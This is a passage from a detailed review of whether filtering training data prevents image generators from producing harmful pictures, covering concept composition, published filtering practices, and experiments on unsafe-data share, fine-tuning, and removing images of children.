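Contact between objects is difficult even for much larger systems. *SEDGE* (2026) compares several recent generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image, on unusual requests such as a peacock eating ice cream. The generators often made mistakes, such as showing the peacock only touching the ice cream.

This difference probably matters for harmful combinations. An insulting picture of a mosque with a pig needs only two recognisable things in separate parts of the scene, while a picture of someone cutting a cat with a knife must show a particular kind of contact between the knife and the cat. Removing training images that show the full combination is therefore more likely to hinder the picture of cruelty than the insulting one, although none of these experiments used harmful pairs.

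Evidence from models trained on ordinary photographs is less controlled. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) describes a method for finding the training images that most influenced each concept in a generated picture. For a picture Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated of a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, the method retrieved separate images of teddy bears, skateboards and Times Square. This is consistent with the model assembling the scene from parts, but the method searches for each concept separately, so it cannot rule out that the training data also contained a similar complete scene.

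A check in *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models* (2025) comes closer to doing so. The paper's model drew a teapot on a mountain, and none of the five most similar pictures in its image training set, ImageNet, showed such a scene. The check could have missed one because it covered only five pictures, chosen by a similarity score, but the result agrees with the controlled experiments.

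### What deleting data can reach

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain more generally why deletion has limits in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing the effect of certain data from a trained model, or for stopping it from producing certain content. The usual benchmark is a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Such retraining is data filtering applied late, so their analysis of it also applies to developers who filter before the first training run.

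They distinguish three things that someone might want to remove:

- **Observed information** is data that the model is explicitly given during training. An example is a sentence containing Susan's phone number.
- **Latent information** is not in the training data but can be derived from patterns in it. If one text says that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model could work out that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday.
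- **Higher-order concepts** are more complex combinations of observed and latent information, such as Spider-Man, Cubism or justice. Bogen and colleagues admit that the line between these and other latent information is somewhat arbitrary.

Deleting data directly removes only observed information. Even after a developer deletes every photograph of a pig in a mosque from a training set, the remaining photographs of pigs and of courtyards contain latent information about what a pig would look like in a mosque courtyard. Removing pictures may weaken this latent information indirectly, but researchers do not understand the relationship well enough to guarantee it.

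A generator does not need to have learned the insult in a picture, which is a higher-order concept, to draw that picture. Zhang and colleagues examined which regions of its pictures FLUX linked to different words. FLUX located ordinary things such as cotton or beer correctly, but did not link words for the harm to the combination of objects that caused it. These are a few illustrations, and it's not obvious which part of a picture should be linked to a word for an abstract harm. But they fit the view that a model can draw an offensive scene without representing what makes it offensive. If so, deleting material that explains the offence would not help.

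Bogen and colleagues also describe how hard it is to decide how much to delete. To stop a model drawing Spider-Man, a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of him, but might leave in photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Removing everything related to comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form might work, but would ruin the model for other purposes.

Their example of a real generator is CommonCanvas, whose developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because people had shared their own photographs from places like Disney World. This problem differs from composition because Mickey Mouse was in the training data, in pictures that the selection rule allowed. A developer who tries to filter out a harmful combination faces both problems, since the filter may miss some pictures of the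 combination, and the model may be able to assemble it from its parts anyway.

Bogen and colleagues separate removal, which takes data out of training, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. Suppression includes changes to the trained model as well as content filters. Neither can replace the other. A filter that hides someone's photograph does not satisfy a law that requires a company to delete it, and deleting the photograph does not ensure that the model never draws the person. They add that suppression is imperfect too. The limits of data filtering alone are therefore no reason to expect logic-oriented alignment to succeed, because that approach would also have to act on latent information.

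### How much the argument proves

There is good evidence that removing pictures of a harmful combination from the training data is not enough to stop a model from generating it. Models trained on known data have drawn combinations that their developers withheld, and they do so most reliably when few combinations are missing and the parts can occupy separate areas of the image. Many of the TwoHamsters pairs are of this kind. The experiments do not prove that every generator can assemble every harmful pair, but a developer who relied on this filter alone would be counting on the model failing to combine concepts, a failure that other developers are trying to fix.

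The argument does not rule out removing one of the component concepts from the training data, rather than only the harmful combination, because a generator that has never learned a concept cannot combine it with others. The objection is that a useful generator must learn these concepts. That is a judgement about how much usefulness would be lost, and the answer will differ between nudity and pigs. How well this kind of filtering works has to be measured. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested it with pictures of children in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, and found that it gave limited protection and made the model less general.

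Okawa and colleagues varied the number of training pictures that introduced blue, or triangles, from 0 to 300. The model learned to change colour from about ten pictures but needed more to change shape. It also needed more examples to produce combinations held out of the training set than to produce those in it. These results suggest that a developer may not need a perfect filter, as long as fewer examples remain than the model needs to learn the harmful combination.

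Applying this to a commercial generator would be risky. Ten pictures out of 5,000 is 0.2%, which would be two million pictures in a training set of a billion. If the absolute number matters more than the share, the safe limit could be closer to ten. The experiment also suggests that a filter that misses some pictures might weaken a model's ability to combine a part with other things before it destroys the ability to draw the part at all, which is what a developer would want. This needs testing on realistic images.

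The evidence does not establish the strongest reading of "fundamentally inadequate", that no change to the training data can help. Zhang and colleagues did not train a generator on filtered data, but inferred their conclusion about filtering from how finished models behave. As far as anyone knows, the developers of those models never filtered for these pairs, so the high rates of harmful output reflect training without such a filter.

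Researchers could test the argument directly by training the same generator on four versions of the data: all of it, the data without pictures of the harmful pair, the data without one of the pair's two concepts, and the data with the same number of pictures removed at random. The random removal would separate the effect of the filter from the effect of having less data. Comparing the models' defence rates and concept retention would show what each kind of filtering achieves. A small-scale test need not take much compute, since Jeong and colleagues trained each of their models in about five hours on four A100 processors. Friedrich and colleagues have already varied the amount of unsafe material in a generator's training data, so the basic method is available.

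Supporters of data filtering can also reply that filtering may be worth doing even if it doesn't remove an ability. Bogen and colleagues accept that removing data may make similar outputs less likely. The composition experiments support this for small models, which learned held-out combinations later than those in their training data and drew them less accurately or with visible distortions. Filtering may weaken a large generator much less. FLUX.1 drew both concepts in nearly every TwoHamsters picture, and it seems unlikely that its training data held many examples of all 51 pairs, although the benchmark provides no way to check.

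The benefit of a lower rate depends on whether the user wants a harmful picture. Suppose filtering cuts the chance of a harmful picture from 90% to 30% per attempt. Someone who makes a single picture with no harmful intention is then a third as likely to get a harmful one. Someone who wants a harmful picture and makes ten attempts will still succeed about 97% of the time, because $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$. Lower picture quality also reduces some harms more than others. A clumsy picture of a pig in a mosque is still an insult, but a picture meant to pass as a photograph of a real event becomes less useful when its objects are warped.

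When the combination itself is illegal, as with sexual imagery of children, developers have a reason to remove it from the training data regardless of how this affects the generator's abilities. Bogen and colleagues say that removal may be necessary in this case but is still not sufficient.

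## Filtering unsafe images out of the training data

Developers who filter training data mostly remove images that are unsafe by themselves, such as pornography and gore, and do not look for particular combinations of concepts. This can still reduce some harmful combinations, because a model trained on few images of nudity or wounds is less able to combine them with other concepts. Researchers have tested this kind of filter far more than any filter aimed at pairs of concepts.

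### Choosing what to remove

The developer starts with a policy listing the kinds of image to exclude, then chooses a classifier to score the training images and discards those that score above a chosen threshold. After training the generator on the rest, the developer measures its unsafe rate, the share of generated images that a specified safety classifier flags on a specified set of prompts. To measure the filter's effect, the developer must also train a second generator in the same way on unfiltered data. Such comparisons are rare, and they double the compute needed for training.

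Unsafe images are usually a small minority, so even a good classifier can remove more harmless images than unsafe ones. Suppose 1% of 100 million images are unsafe, and the classifier catches 95% of these but also flags 4% of the harmless ones. The developer would remove about 4.9 million images, fewer than one in five of them unsafe, and would still leave 50,000 unsafe images in the training data. A lower threshold would catch more of those 50,000 but also discard more harmless images.

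OpenAI accepted this drawback when it filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for DALL·E 2, according to its 2022 account. It reasoned that making a model forget something is much harder than teaching it something new later. Staff wrote a specification for each category, gathered a few hundred matching and a few hundred non-matching examples, and trained a classifier on them. To reduce false alarms, they had people label images the classifier had flagged. To find unsafe images it was missing, they searched the dataset for pictures similar to unsafe examples it tended to misclassify, and had people label those too. The final filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and OpenAI says most of the removed images did not break its policy.

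Some developers now use several classifiers together. For *MONET* (2026), an open dataset of captioned pictures drawn mainly from the web, the developers dropped 1.29 million images that an earlier safety review had flagged, then another 1.19 million that at least one of three classifiers flagged. This removed 2.1% of the images. They then looked through the 100 closest matches to a small set of known unsafe images and found no more to remove. But when Friedrich and colleagues ran four other classifiers over 1.5 million of MONET's photographs, at least one of the four flagged 6.1% of them. Many of those may be false alarms, but whether a dataset counts as "clean" still depends on which classifiers and thresholds are used.

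Filtering takes a modest amount of compute. Friedrich and colleagues used about 370 GPU-hours to label 7.94 million images with a seven-billion-parameter classifier, roughly three times the compute needed to train one of their small generators. At that rate, a billion images would take about 47,000 GPU-hours, though smaller classifiers need less compute.

Outsiders can seldom check these choices. In its training-data summary for FLUX 3, Black Forest Labs (2026) describes the images as "safety-filtered" but gives no threshold or count of removed images. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter for sexual, violent and other offensive material as one step in a longer process that also removes small and duplicate images. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that developers usually do not disclose such details. For its own training run, the study used an unsafe-score threshold of 0.2,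 which kept over 90% of a popular dataset.

### DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2

To test its filter, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The version trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit and graphic content when prompted for it, though OpenAI gave no figures.

The filter also unintentionally increased gender bias. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men. OpenAI counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% but that of "man" by only 6%. As possible causes, it suggested that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often and that the classifier itself was biased.

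OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image $x$ came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and used the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Images that resemble those the filter removed therefore get more weight. OpenAI kept this classifier weak so that it would pick up broad categories, such as pictures of women, without relearning the filter's rule. The weighting brought the frequencies of both words to within about 1% of their original values.

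For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This kept more training data and reduced the bias against generating women. Filters that select for quality can also introduce bias. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined a widely used method that keeps images whose captions match them well, and found that it removed data linked to women, LGBTQ+ people and non-Western regions at higher rates. Some sexually explicit images passed both that filter and a safety filter.

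Stability AI filtered more aggressively for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a public collection of web pictures. *LAION-5B* (2022) explains that the collection's creators tagged unsafe images but left most of them in so that users could decide what to exclude. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives an unsafe-score threshold of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company said that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made people harder to generate.

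Version 2.1 followed within weeks. Stability AI trained the 2.0 model further with a threshold of 0.98, according to the model card reproduced by Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An image with an unsafe score of 0.9 could now stay in the training data. Version 2.1 is therefore a poor example of strict filtering, which is another reason not to conclude much from its low defence rate on TwoHamsters.

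*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), which introduced the steering method of that name, compared the strictly filtered version 2.0 with the unfiltered version 1.4. The table shows how often two classifiers flagged the images as inappropriate, with and without steering.

| Prompts | Version 1.4 (%) | Version 2.0 (%) | Version 1.4 with steering (%) | Version 2.0 with steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
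| Sexual | 35 | 29 | 6 | 5 |
| All seven harm categories | 39 | 40 | 9 | 10 |
| A nationality or ethnicity plus "body" | 36 | 12 | 9 | 6 |

The filter helped most with short prompts such as "Japanese body", which had often produced nudity that the user had not asked for. It helped much less with sexual prompts, and it did not reduce unsafe images overall because it was not designed to remove violence or hate. One of the two classifiers often flags harmless pictures, at a rate of about 10% across all categories according to the paper, so the filter's true effect on sexual prompts may be somewhat larger.

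Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes a new text encoder as well as the filter. Fortune (2022) reported that users could no longer easily imitate named artists, and that the company's founder attributed this to how the new version encoded data, not to the removal of artists' work. The new encoder could also have changed how the model responded to sexual prompts.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) found a larger improvement across versions of Stable Diffusion in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*. They gave three versions 1,334 prompts, most of them sexual, and generated ten images from each. The unsafe rate fell from 20.9% in version 1.5 to 14.4% in version 2.1 and 11.3% in SDXL. They attribute the drop to filtering, although Stability AI has not disclosed how it filtered SDXL's data. Version 2.1 still produced nude figures when a prompt named certain artists' styles without mentioning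 nudity.

*Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) gives a reason to keep some unsafe data, because a model that has seen such material can better tell it apart from acceptable material, which helps a developer steer the model away from it. Steering worked about as well on the filtered version 2.0 as on the unfiltered model, so the figures do not show this drawback of filtering. A more thoroughly filtered version might respond differently.

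### An experiment that changed only the data

In *No Safe Dose*, published in May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same generator many times, changing only the training images. The generator, PRX, has a 1.2-billion-parameter backbone and uses the language model T5-Gemma as its frozen text encoder. Each main run lasted 100,000 steps with 256 images per step.

Friedrich and colleagues' full dataset contained 7.94 million synthetic pictures, made mostly with FLUX and Midjourney. The classifier LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%, as unsafe in one of nine categories, including violence, nudity, weapons, hate and self-harm. The researchers trained one model on the whole dataset and another without the flagged images. For two more models, they repeated flagged images until these made up 5% and 9.6% of the data. They also used three smaller datasets to help separate the effect of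 the share of unsafe images from the effect of their number.

Each model then generated 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from prompts aimed at the nine categories. Friedrich and colleagues call the second set of prompts adversarial, although they took many of the test prompts from sites such as Civitai, where people share image models and pictures.

| Training images | Unsafe share (%) | Unsafe images, counting repeats | Unsafe rate (%) |
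|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million, flagged images removed | 0 | 0 | 16.6 |
| 7.94 million | 1.2 | 96,000 | 20.6 |
| 8.24 million | 5.0 | 412,000 | 25.5 |
| 8.64 million | 9.6 | 829,000 | 26.4 |
| 1 million | 1.2 | 12,100 | 21.5 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 1,200 | 23.5 |
| 1 million | 9.6 | 96,000 | 26.2 |

More unsafe training data led to more unsafe pictures, but the effect levelled off. The rates in the table come from the classifier LlavaGuard. Three other classifiers gave different rates, and the four results for the model trained without flagged images ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. With all four, that model's rate was lower than that of the model trained on the full dataset. A larger version of the generator, with 3.6 billion parameters, had nearly the same rates, 16.3% when trained without flagged images and 19.7% when trained with them.

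Friedrich and colleagues summarise the pattern with a curve in which $p$ is the unsafe share of the training data, in per cent:

$$\text{unsafe rate}=16.6+10.6\cdot\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16}+p^{1.16}}$$

The curve approaches a ceiling of about 27% and reaches half of the possible increase at $p=1.2$. The paper's conclusion that uncurated web data already has half its possible effect reads too much into the fit. The curve has four adjustable parameters but was fitted to data at only four values of $p$, and the training pictures were synthetic, not from the web. All the datasets with a high unsafe share also reused the same 96,000 pictures, so the curve may level off partly because they contained too few new pictures.

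Results from the smaller datasets suggest that the share of unsafe images matters more than their number. With the same 96,000 flagged images, the unsafe rate was 20.6% when the dataset had 7.94 million pictures and 26.2% when it had one million. When the share stayed at 1.2%, cutting the dataset from 7.94 million pictures to one million did not change the unsafe rate by a statistically significant amount. The rate was higher with only 100,000 pictures, perhaps because a dataset that small produces a worse model in general.

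When every run has the same length, a model trained on a larger share of unsafe images also sees more of them, so either the share or the number could explain the higher unsafe rate. Over 100,000 steps, the model sees 25.6 million images, counting repeats. About 310,000 of these are unsafe if the share is 1.2%, and about 2.5 million if it is 9.6%. To separate the two effects, Friedrich and colleagues trained a model with a 0.6% share for twice as long, so that it saw about as many unsafe images as the 1.2% model. Its unsafe rate was 18.8%, compared with 20.0% for the 1.2% model on the same 4,000 prompts. The gap is small and comes from one run, but the rate hardly changed during the extra training, which is consistent with the number of unsafe images mattering little. If this holds for much larger datasets, a few thousand unsafe images missed by the filter among a billion would do little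 harm.

Chance differences between training runs are large enough to matter. Friedrich and colleagues trained five models with the flagged images and five without, varying only the random starting point, and tested each with five random seeds for image generation. The unfiltered models averaged 21.8%. The filtered ones averaged 17.7%, with individual results from 11.4% to 20.1%. In both published grids of results, the first row is identical to the first column, which looks like a copying error. Excluding that row and column gives averages of 21.7% and 17.9%, so the filter's benefit is still about four percentage points.

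### How much risk the filter removed

Friedrich and colleagues report that a model trained on data that was 1.2% unsafe produced unsafe pictures 20.6% of the time, which they call a "17-fold amplification". But a model trained without the flagged images still did so 16.6% of the time, so those images account for only about four percentage points, roughly three times their share of the data. This ratio also depends on the test, in which nine out of ten prompts asked for something unsafe. On safe prompts, the model trained with the flagged images produced unsafe pictures 0.9% of the time, less than the 1.2% in its training data.

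All seven models produced unsafe images 0.5% to 1.5% of the time on safe prompts, with no sign that filtering helped. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that unsafe training data is "invisible to benign users". That conclusion may be too general, since the filter in Stable Diffusion 2.0 seems to have prevented a good deal of unrequested nudity. OpenAI also found that early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, such as one describing a woman with her mouth open in shock. A test set of 1,000 safe prompts might contain few such prompts.

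On adversarial prompts, the unsafe rate fell from 28.2% with the 5% dataset to 18.3% with a dataset containing no flagged images. The claim that filtering removes about 35% of adversarial risk comes from this comparison. But the 5% dataset was artificially made by repeating unsafe pictures. Filtering the original dataset lowered the rate from 22.8% to 18.3%, a reduction of about 20%. A developer whose data resembles the original should expect a reduction closer to 20%.

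Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality. FID, which compares generated pictures with real photographs as a group, was 28.1 for the filtered model and 27.9 for the unfiltered one (lower is better). The two models also scored almost the same on matching the caption and appealing to human taste. This is good evidence that removing 1.2% of the images did not damage ordinary pictures, but these averages would not reveal a loss in a narrow area, such as medical illustration, or the kind of gender bias that OpenAI found.

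Friedrich's employer, Black Forest Labs, supplied some of the computing power and benefits if people believe filtering works. But the study reports that filtering is insufficient, and Friedrich and colleagues share their models, generated images and safety labels with researchers who request access.

### The unsafe pictures that remain

The 16.6% floor might exist because LlavaGuard missed unsafe training images. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that all four classifiers considered safe, which removed another 14.7% of the data. The unsafe rate fell only to 13.6%. Part of this drop might have come from using a different set of images, but the stricter filter still gave a lower rate, 13.8% against 15.3%, when both datasets had 769,000 images.

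Synthetic training pictures were not the cause either, since a model trained on 1.49 million real photographs that had passed LlavaGuard had an unsafe rate of 23.1%. That is higher than the rate for the unfiltered synthetic dataset, which is a warning for developers who train on web data. The reason is unclear, because the photographs also differed from the synthetic pictures in subject and style. The study also included no model trained on unfiltered photographs, so the result doesn't show how much the filter helped.

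Changing the text encoder had a larger effect than filtering. Friedrich and colleagues repeated the experiment with CLIP and with SafeCLIP, its safety-trained version:

| Text encoder | Unsafe rate, original data (%) | Unsafe rate, flagged images removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 20.6 | 16.6 |
| CLIP | 18.5 | 14.7 |
| SafeCLIP | 13.0 | 9.6 |

The effects of filtering and SafeCLIP add together. Filtering lowered the rate by three to four points with every encoder, and the rate was about five points lower with SafeCLIP than with ordinary CLIP. SafeCLIP's pictures scored about as well as CLIP's, but both scored lower than T5-Gemma's on the measure of human taste, so switching from a language model to SafeCLIP may reduce image quality somewhat.

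Friedrich and colleagues infer that the rest of the floor comes mainly from the backbone, which can "compose unsafe content from individually safe training images". As evidence, they calculated the average difference between T5-Gemma's embeddings of unsafe and safe prompts, then removed that direction from the embeddings during generation. The unsafe rate was 15.6% before and 16.8% after. This rules out the simple explanation that one direction in the encoder carries the unsafe meaning. But an encoder could easily spread that meaning over many directions, and SafeCLIP's success shows that the encoder has considerable influence.

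Composition is a reasonable explanation, since small models drew combinations missing from their training data in other experiments, but Friedrich and colleagues did not test it with harmful pairs. Their prompts asked for nine broad kinds of unsafe content, and more than a third of the floor images they examined came from prompts for nudity or sexual content. A model might produce these by extending what it learned from swimwear, statues and other pictures that the filter allowed. That would be closer to filling in a missing part of a familiar subject than to combining separate concepts, such as a pig and a mosque.

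Classifier errors could also explain some of the floor. After 25,000 training steps, the model trained without flagged images still produced poor pictures, and its unsafe rate was 33.5%, about double its final rate. It is unlikely that the model had learned more about unsafe content by then than by the end of training. LlavaGuard may have been flagging distorted bodies, and Friedrich and colleagues report elsewhere that badly degraded pictures trigger it. People would need to inspect the remaining images to find out how many are harmful and how many of those combine harmless parts.

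The filtered model's output for the same prompt can also be safe on one attempt and unsafe on the next. When Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 prompts through the model 16 times each, 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe image, 2% always did, and about 40% did only sometimes. Testing each prompt once would therefore miss many of the prompts that can produce unsafe images.

### Which harms respond to filtering

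The next table gives results for seven of the nine categories. The last three columns show the percentage of all 10,000 generated pictures that LlavaGuard placed in each category, so 0.57% means 57 pictures.

| Category | Share of flagged training images (%) | Output, no flagged images (%) | Output, 1.2% flagged (%) | Output, 9.6% flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9 | 2.71 | 4.54 | 5.07 |
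| Sexual content | 13.7 | 2.39 | 3.20 | 3.88 |
| Violence | 14.3 | 4.98 | 5.47 | 7.11 |
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5 | 2.92 | 3.72 | 3.68 |
| Animal cruelty | 1.6 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.99 |
| Hate | 3.2 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Self-harm | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

Removing the flagged images from the original dataset cut nudity by 40% and sexual content by 25%. Hate and self-harm rose slightly, by 12 and 5 pictures respectively, probably by chance.

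Friedrich and colleagues' explanation is that a model must learn what a naked body looks like to draw one convincingly, and filtering removes most of the examples. A hateful picture may contain only ordinary people, objects and gestures, with the harm coming from how a viewer interprets them. The model can learn to draw all of these from pictures that no filter would remove. This matches the distinction in TwoHamsters between harms of depiction and harms of meaning, and suggests that an ordinary safety filter would do little to prevent images of a mosque with a pig. It could do more to prevent images of cruelty to animals, which became 26% less common when the flagged images were removed.

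Another possible explanation is that the filter had little to remove, since only about 3,000 of the flagged images showed hate and about 200 showed self-harm. For the datasets with more unsafe images, Friedrich and colleagues added equal numbers of repeated images from every category, which gave the rare categories a much larger share. Hate then rose from 57 pictures to 121, and self-harm from 23 to 60. Training data may therefore affect these categories after all when there is enough of it. The self-harm result is hard to interpret, because each self-harm image in the training data had to be repeated about 400 times.

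The number of flagged images in a category is a poor guide to how much filtering will help. Weapons and drugs made up the largest group of flagged images but accounted for 0.8 points of the filter's effect, compared with 1.8 for nudity. Models can probably learn what guns and knives look like from pictures that don't break any policy. A developer with a limited budget would do better to filter strictly for nudity and sexual content than to remove as many flagged images as possible.

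Results for released models fit this pattern. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. Nudity stayed roughly level from older to newer models, while hate and self-harm content rose most steeply. The researchers suggest that developers have filtered sexual material but not other categories. Giakoumoglou and colleagues had people judge 1,500 images from five open models, and found harmful content in 89.2% of images from gore prompts but 47.6% of images from sexual prompts. Users had fine-tuned some of the five models on explicit material, and these were especially likely to produce sexual content, so later training can restore what the original developer left out.

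### Fine-tuning after the filter

Fine-tuning on harmless images can undo much of the benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on about 3,100 attractive pictures that none of the four classifiers flagged as unsafe. Every model became more likely to produce unsafe images. The rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the model trained without flagged images, and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the one trained on the original data.

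The gap between the two models therefore shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3. Friedrich and colleagues stress that the models' safety ranking did not change and that the filtered model remained 6.9 points safer than the one with 9.6% unsafe data. But the gap that matters to a developer starting from the original dataset is the 1.3 points, which is smaller than the differences between some runs of the same filtered model and may not be a real advantage. SafeCLIP's benefit lasted better. After a shorter round of fine-tuning, the filtered model had an unsafe rate of 18.6% with SafeCLIP and 24.5% with T5-Gemma.

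The likely reason is that fine-tuning made the models better at drawing in general, including unsafe things that they had previously drawn badly. Friedrich and colleagues did not test this explanation. *SPQR* (2025) found that harmless fine-tuning also weakened several methods of concept erasure, so the problem is not specific to data filtering. Developers should measure the unsafe rate again after the last round of training, because a figure from the end of pre-training may be far too low.

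Fine-tuning can also improve safety when developers design it to. Black Forest Labs says that targeted fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities in its FLUX.2 models by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints. The tests covered sexual images of children and nonconsensual sexual images of real people, and included attempts to combine harmless features into an unlawful image. The company had already filtered nudity and pornography out of the pre-training data, so by its own figures, fine-tuning removed most of the vulnerabilities that remained after filtering.

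## Removing one ingredient of a harmful combination from the training data

Ordinary safety filters leave the concepts that make up most harmful combinations in the training data. Ingredient filtering removes one of those concepts so the generator can't combine it with the other, but the developer also loses every harmless picture of that concept.

Researchers have most often studied sexual imagery of children, which a model might generate by combining concepts learned from ordinary pictures of children and adult sexual material. A developer could remove the sexual material from the training data, the pictures of children or, most drastically, all pictures of people.

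Creţu and colleagues break this kind of defence into four decisions: which concept to remove, how to define it, how to detect it, and which parts of the generator to train from scratch. The last decision matters because a reused text encoder may already represent the concept.

### A generator trained without people

OpenAI tried the most drastic version of this approach first. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) described a generator with 3.5 billion parameters that could make convincing fake photographs. OpenAI did not release that model. It instead released a smaller version, with 300 million parameters, trained on a collection of several hundred million web images from which the researchers had removed pictures of people, violent objects and two hate symbols.

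To build the people filter, they labelled several thousand images and trained a simple classifier on each image's CLIP features. They set its threshold so that it missed fewer than 1% of the pictures containing people. They checked the images it passed from a new batch of 1,024 and found no people.

They then tried to make the finished model draw people and never got a recognisable human. This is the most encouraging result for removing one ingredient from an image generator's training data, but the paper doesn't report how many prompts they tried, and the model was small even for its time.

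When Nichol and colleagues paired the filtered model with a public version of CLIP trained on unfiltered data, the two still produced some face-like images. The model could also still edit existing pictures, and data filtering offers little protection when a user supplies the missing ingredient. A developer who offers editing also needs a content filter for uploaded pictures.

The filtered model could not draw people, which made it useless for most of what users want. It was also worse at combining unusual concepts, such as a hedgehog using a calculator, than a model of the same size trained on OpenAI's full dataset. It drew the recycling symbol less faithfully, which Nichol and colleagues attribute to its smaller training set.

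### Finding the pictures of children

Creţu and colleagues asked whether a narrower filter would be enough. They chose to remove images of children and keep sexual material, because "under 18" is a clearer boundary than "sexually explicit". Their definition of a child covers photographs, artworks and pictures that show only part of the body.

They compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children, including age estimators, keyword searches of captions and models that answer questions about pictures. They used two public datasets, CC3M (general web pictures) and LAION-Face (only pictures with a detectable face). No method found every child. The best on CC3M, which combined a question-answering model with a long list of keywords, found 93.9% of the pictures of children but also flagged 35% of the pictures that showed only adults.

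Labeling LAION-Face with the most accurate method would have cost about $23,400 and taken an estimated 11,920 days if the images were labeled one after another, so the researchers used the same detector as for CC3M.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.27 million | 34.3 million |
| Pictures of children detected (%) | 93.9 | 87.3 |
| Pictures without children wrongly flagged (%) | 35.0 | 18.1 |
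| Share of the dataset removed (%) | 27.2 | 26.7 |
| Pictures of children left (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Their share of the remaining data (%) | 0.6 | 2.1 |

About 41.9% of the 2.27 million images in CC3M contain people, and 16.9% of those show a child. The detector misses 6.1% of the images with children, so an estimated 9,800 remain after filtering. The same figures imply that roughly three quarters of the images removed from CC3M showed no child.

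Even 9,800 pictures is probably far more than a model needs. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimates that text-to-image models can imitate a particular face or art style after training on 200 to 600 examples. The number may differ for a broad category such as children, but if the limit were 600, a detector would have to find 99.6% of the children in CC3M and more than 99.98% of those in LAION-Face.

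### Counting the attempts

Testing these models on abuse imagery would be illegal and unethical, so Creţu and colleagues used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They chose glasses because, like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child.

They trained generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of each dataset, using the design of the first Stable Diffusion models with a ready-made text encoder. The filtered and unfiltered models started from the same weights and saw their data in the same order, so that differences between them would come from the filter. They had 1,135 online raters judge the results, with about five ratings per picture. A rating counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident that the picture showed a child wearing glasses.

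Creţu and colleagues measure security by the number of attempts someone needs to be fairly sure of getting the unwanted picture. If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-r)^n$. Their measure is the smallest $n$ for which

$$1-(1-r)^n \ge 0.95$$

The filtered CC3M model needed 12 attempts. The success rate $r$ was therefore at least $1-0.05^{1/12}$, or 22.1%, but below $1-0.05^{1/11}$, or 23.8%, because 11 attempts were too few. The filtered LAION-Face model needed 9 attempts, which implies a success rate of 28% to 31%. More determined efforts to get around the filter reduced the number of attempts needed to 9 for CC3M and 7 for LAION-Face.

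The filter had an effect, since raters were much less confident that the filtered models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses, but 12 attempts take only minutes. When $r$ is small, the number of attempts is about $3/r$, so a defence that forced someone to make 10,000 attempts would have to reduce $r$ to about 0.03%. A developer would have to generate and check thousands of pictures to show that a model's rate was that low.

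Creţu and colleagues also count the time needed to alter a model before using it. If altering it takes $t_1$ and each attempt takes $t_2$, they would call the model secure against a given method when

$$t_1 + t_2\,n \ge t_{\max}$$

where $t_{\max}$ is a period the developer chooses, such as 20 years. For a hosted service whose users cannot alter the model, $t_1$ is zero and security depends on $n$. For an open-weight model, they argue that altering it should take about as much effort as training a new one.

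The people in the filtered models' pictures looked much older. Among the pictures that raters judged to show a child wearing glasses, the average apparent age rose from 7.6 to 15.0 on CC3M and from 7.4 to 15.4 on LAION-Face. This is probably because the filter left plenty of young adults in the data, and the models drew on what they had learned from them. This could also explain why OpenAI's people filter worked better, since removing all people leaves nothing similar to learn from.

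The change in age makes the result harder to interpret. Any picture that seemed to show someone under 18 counted as a success, and an older teenager can look much like an adult. The filter may therefore have suppressed pictures of younger children more effectively than the 12 and 9 attempts suggest. This makes little legal difference, because the US definition of child sexual abuse material covers everyone under 18.

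### Retraining and perfect filtering

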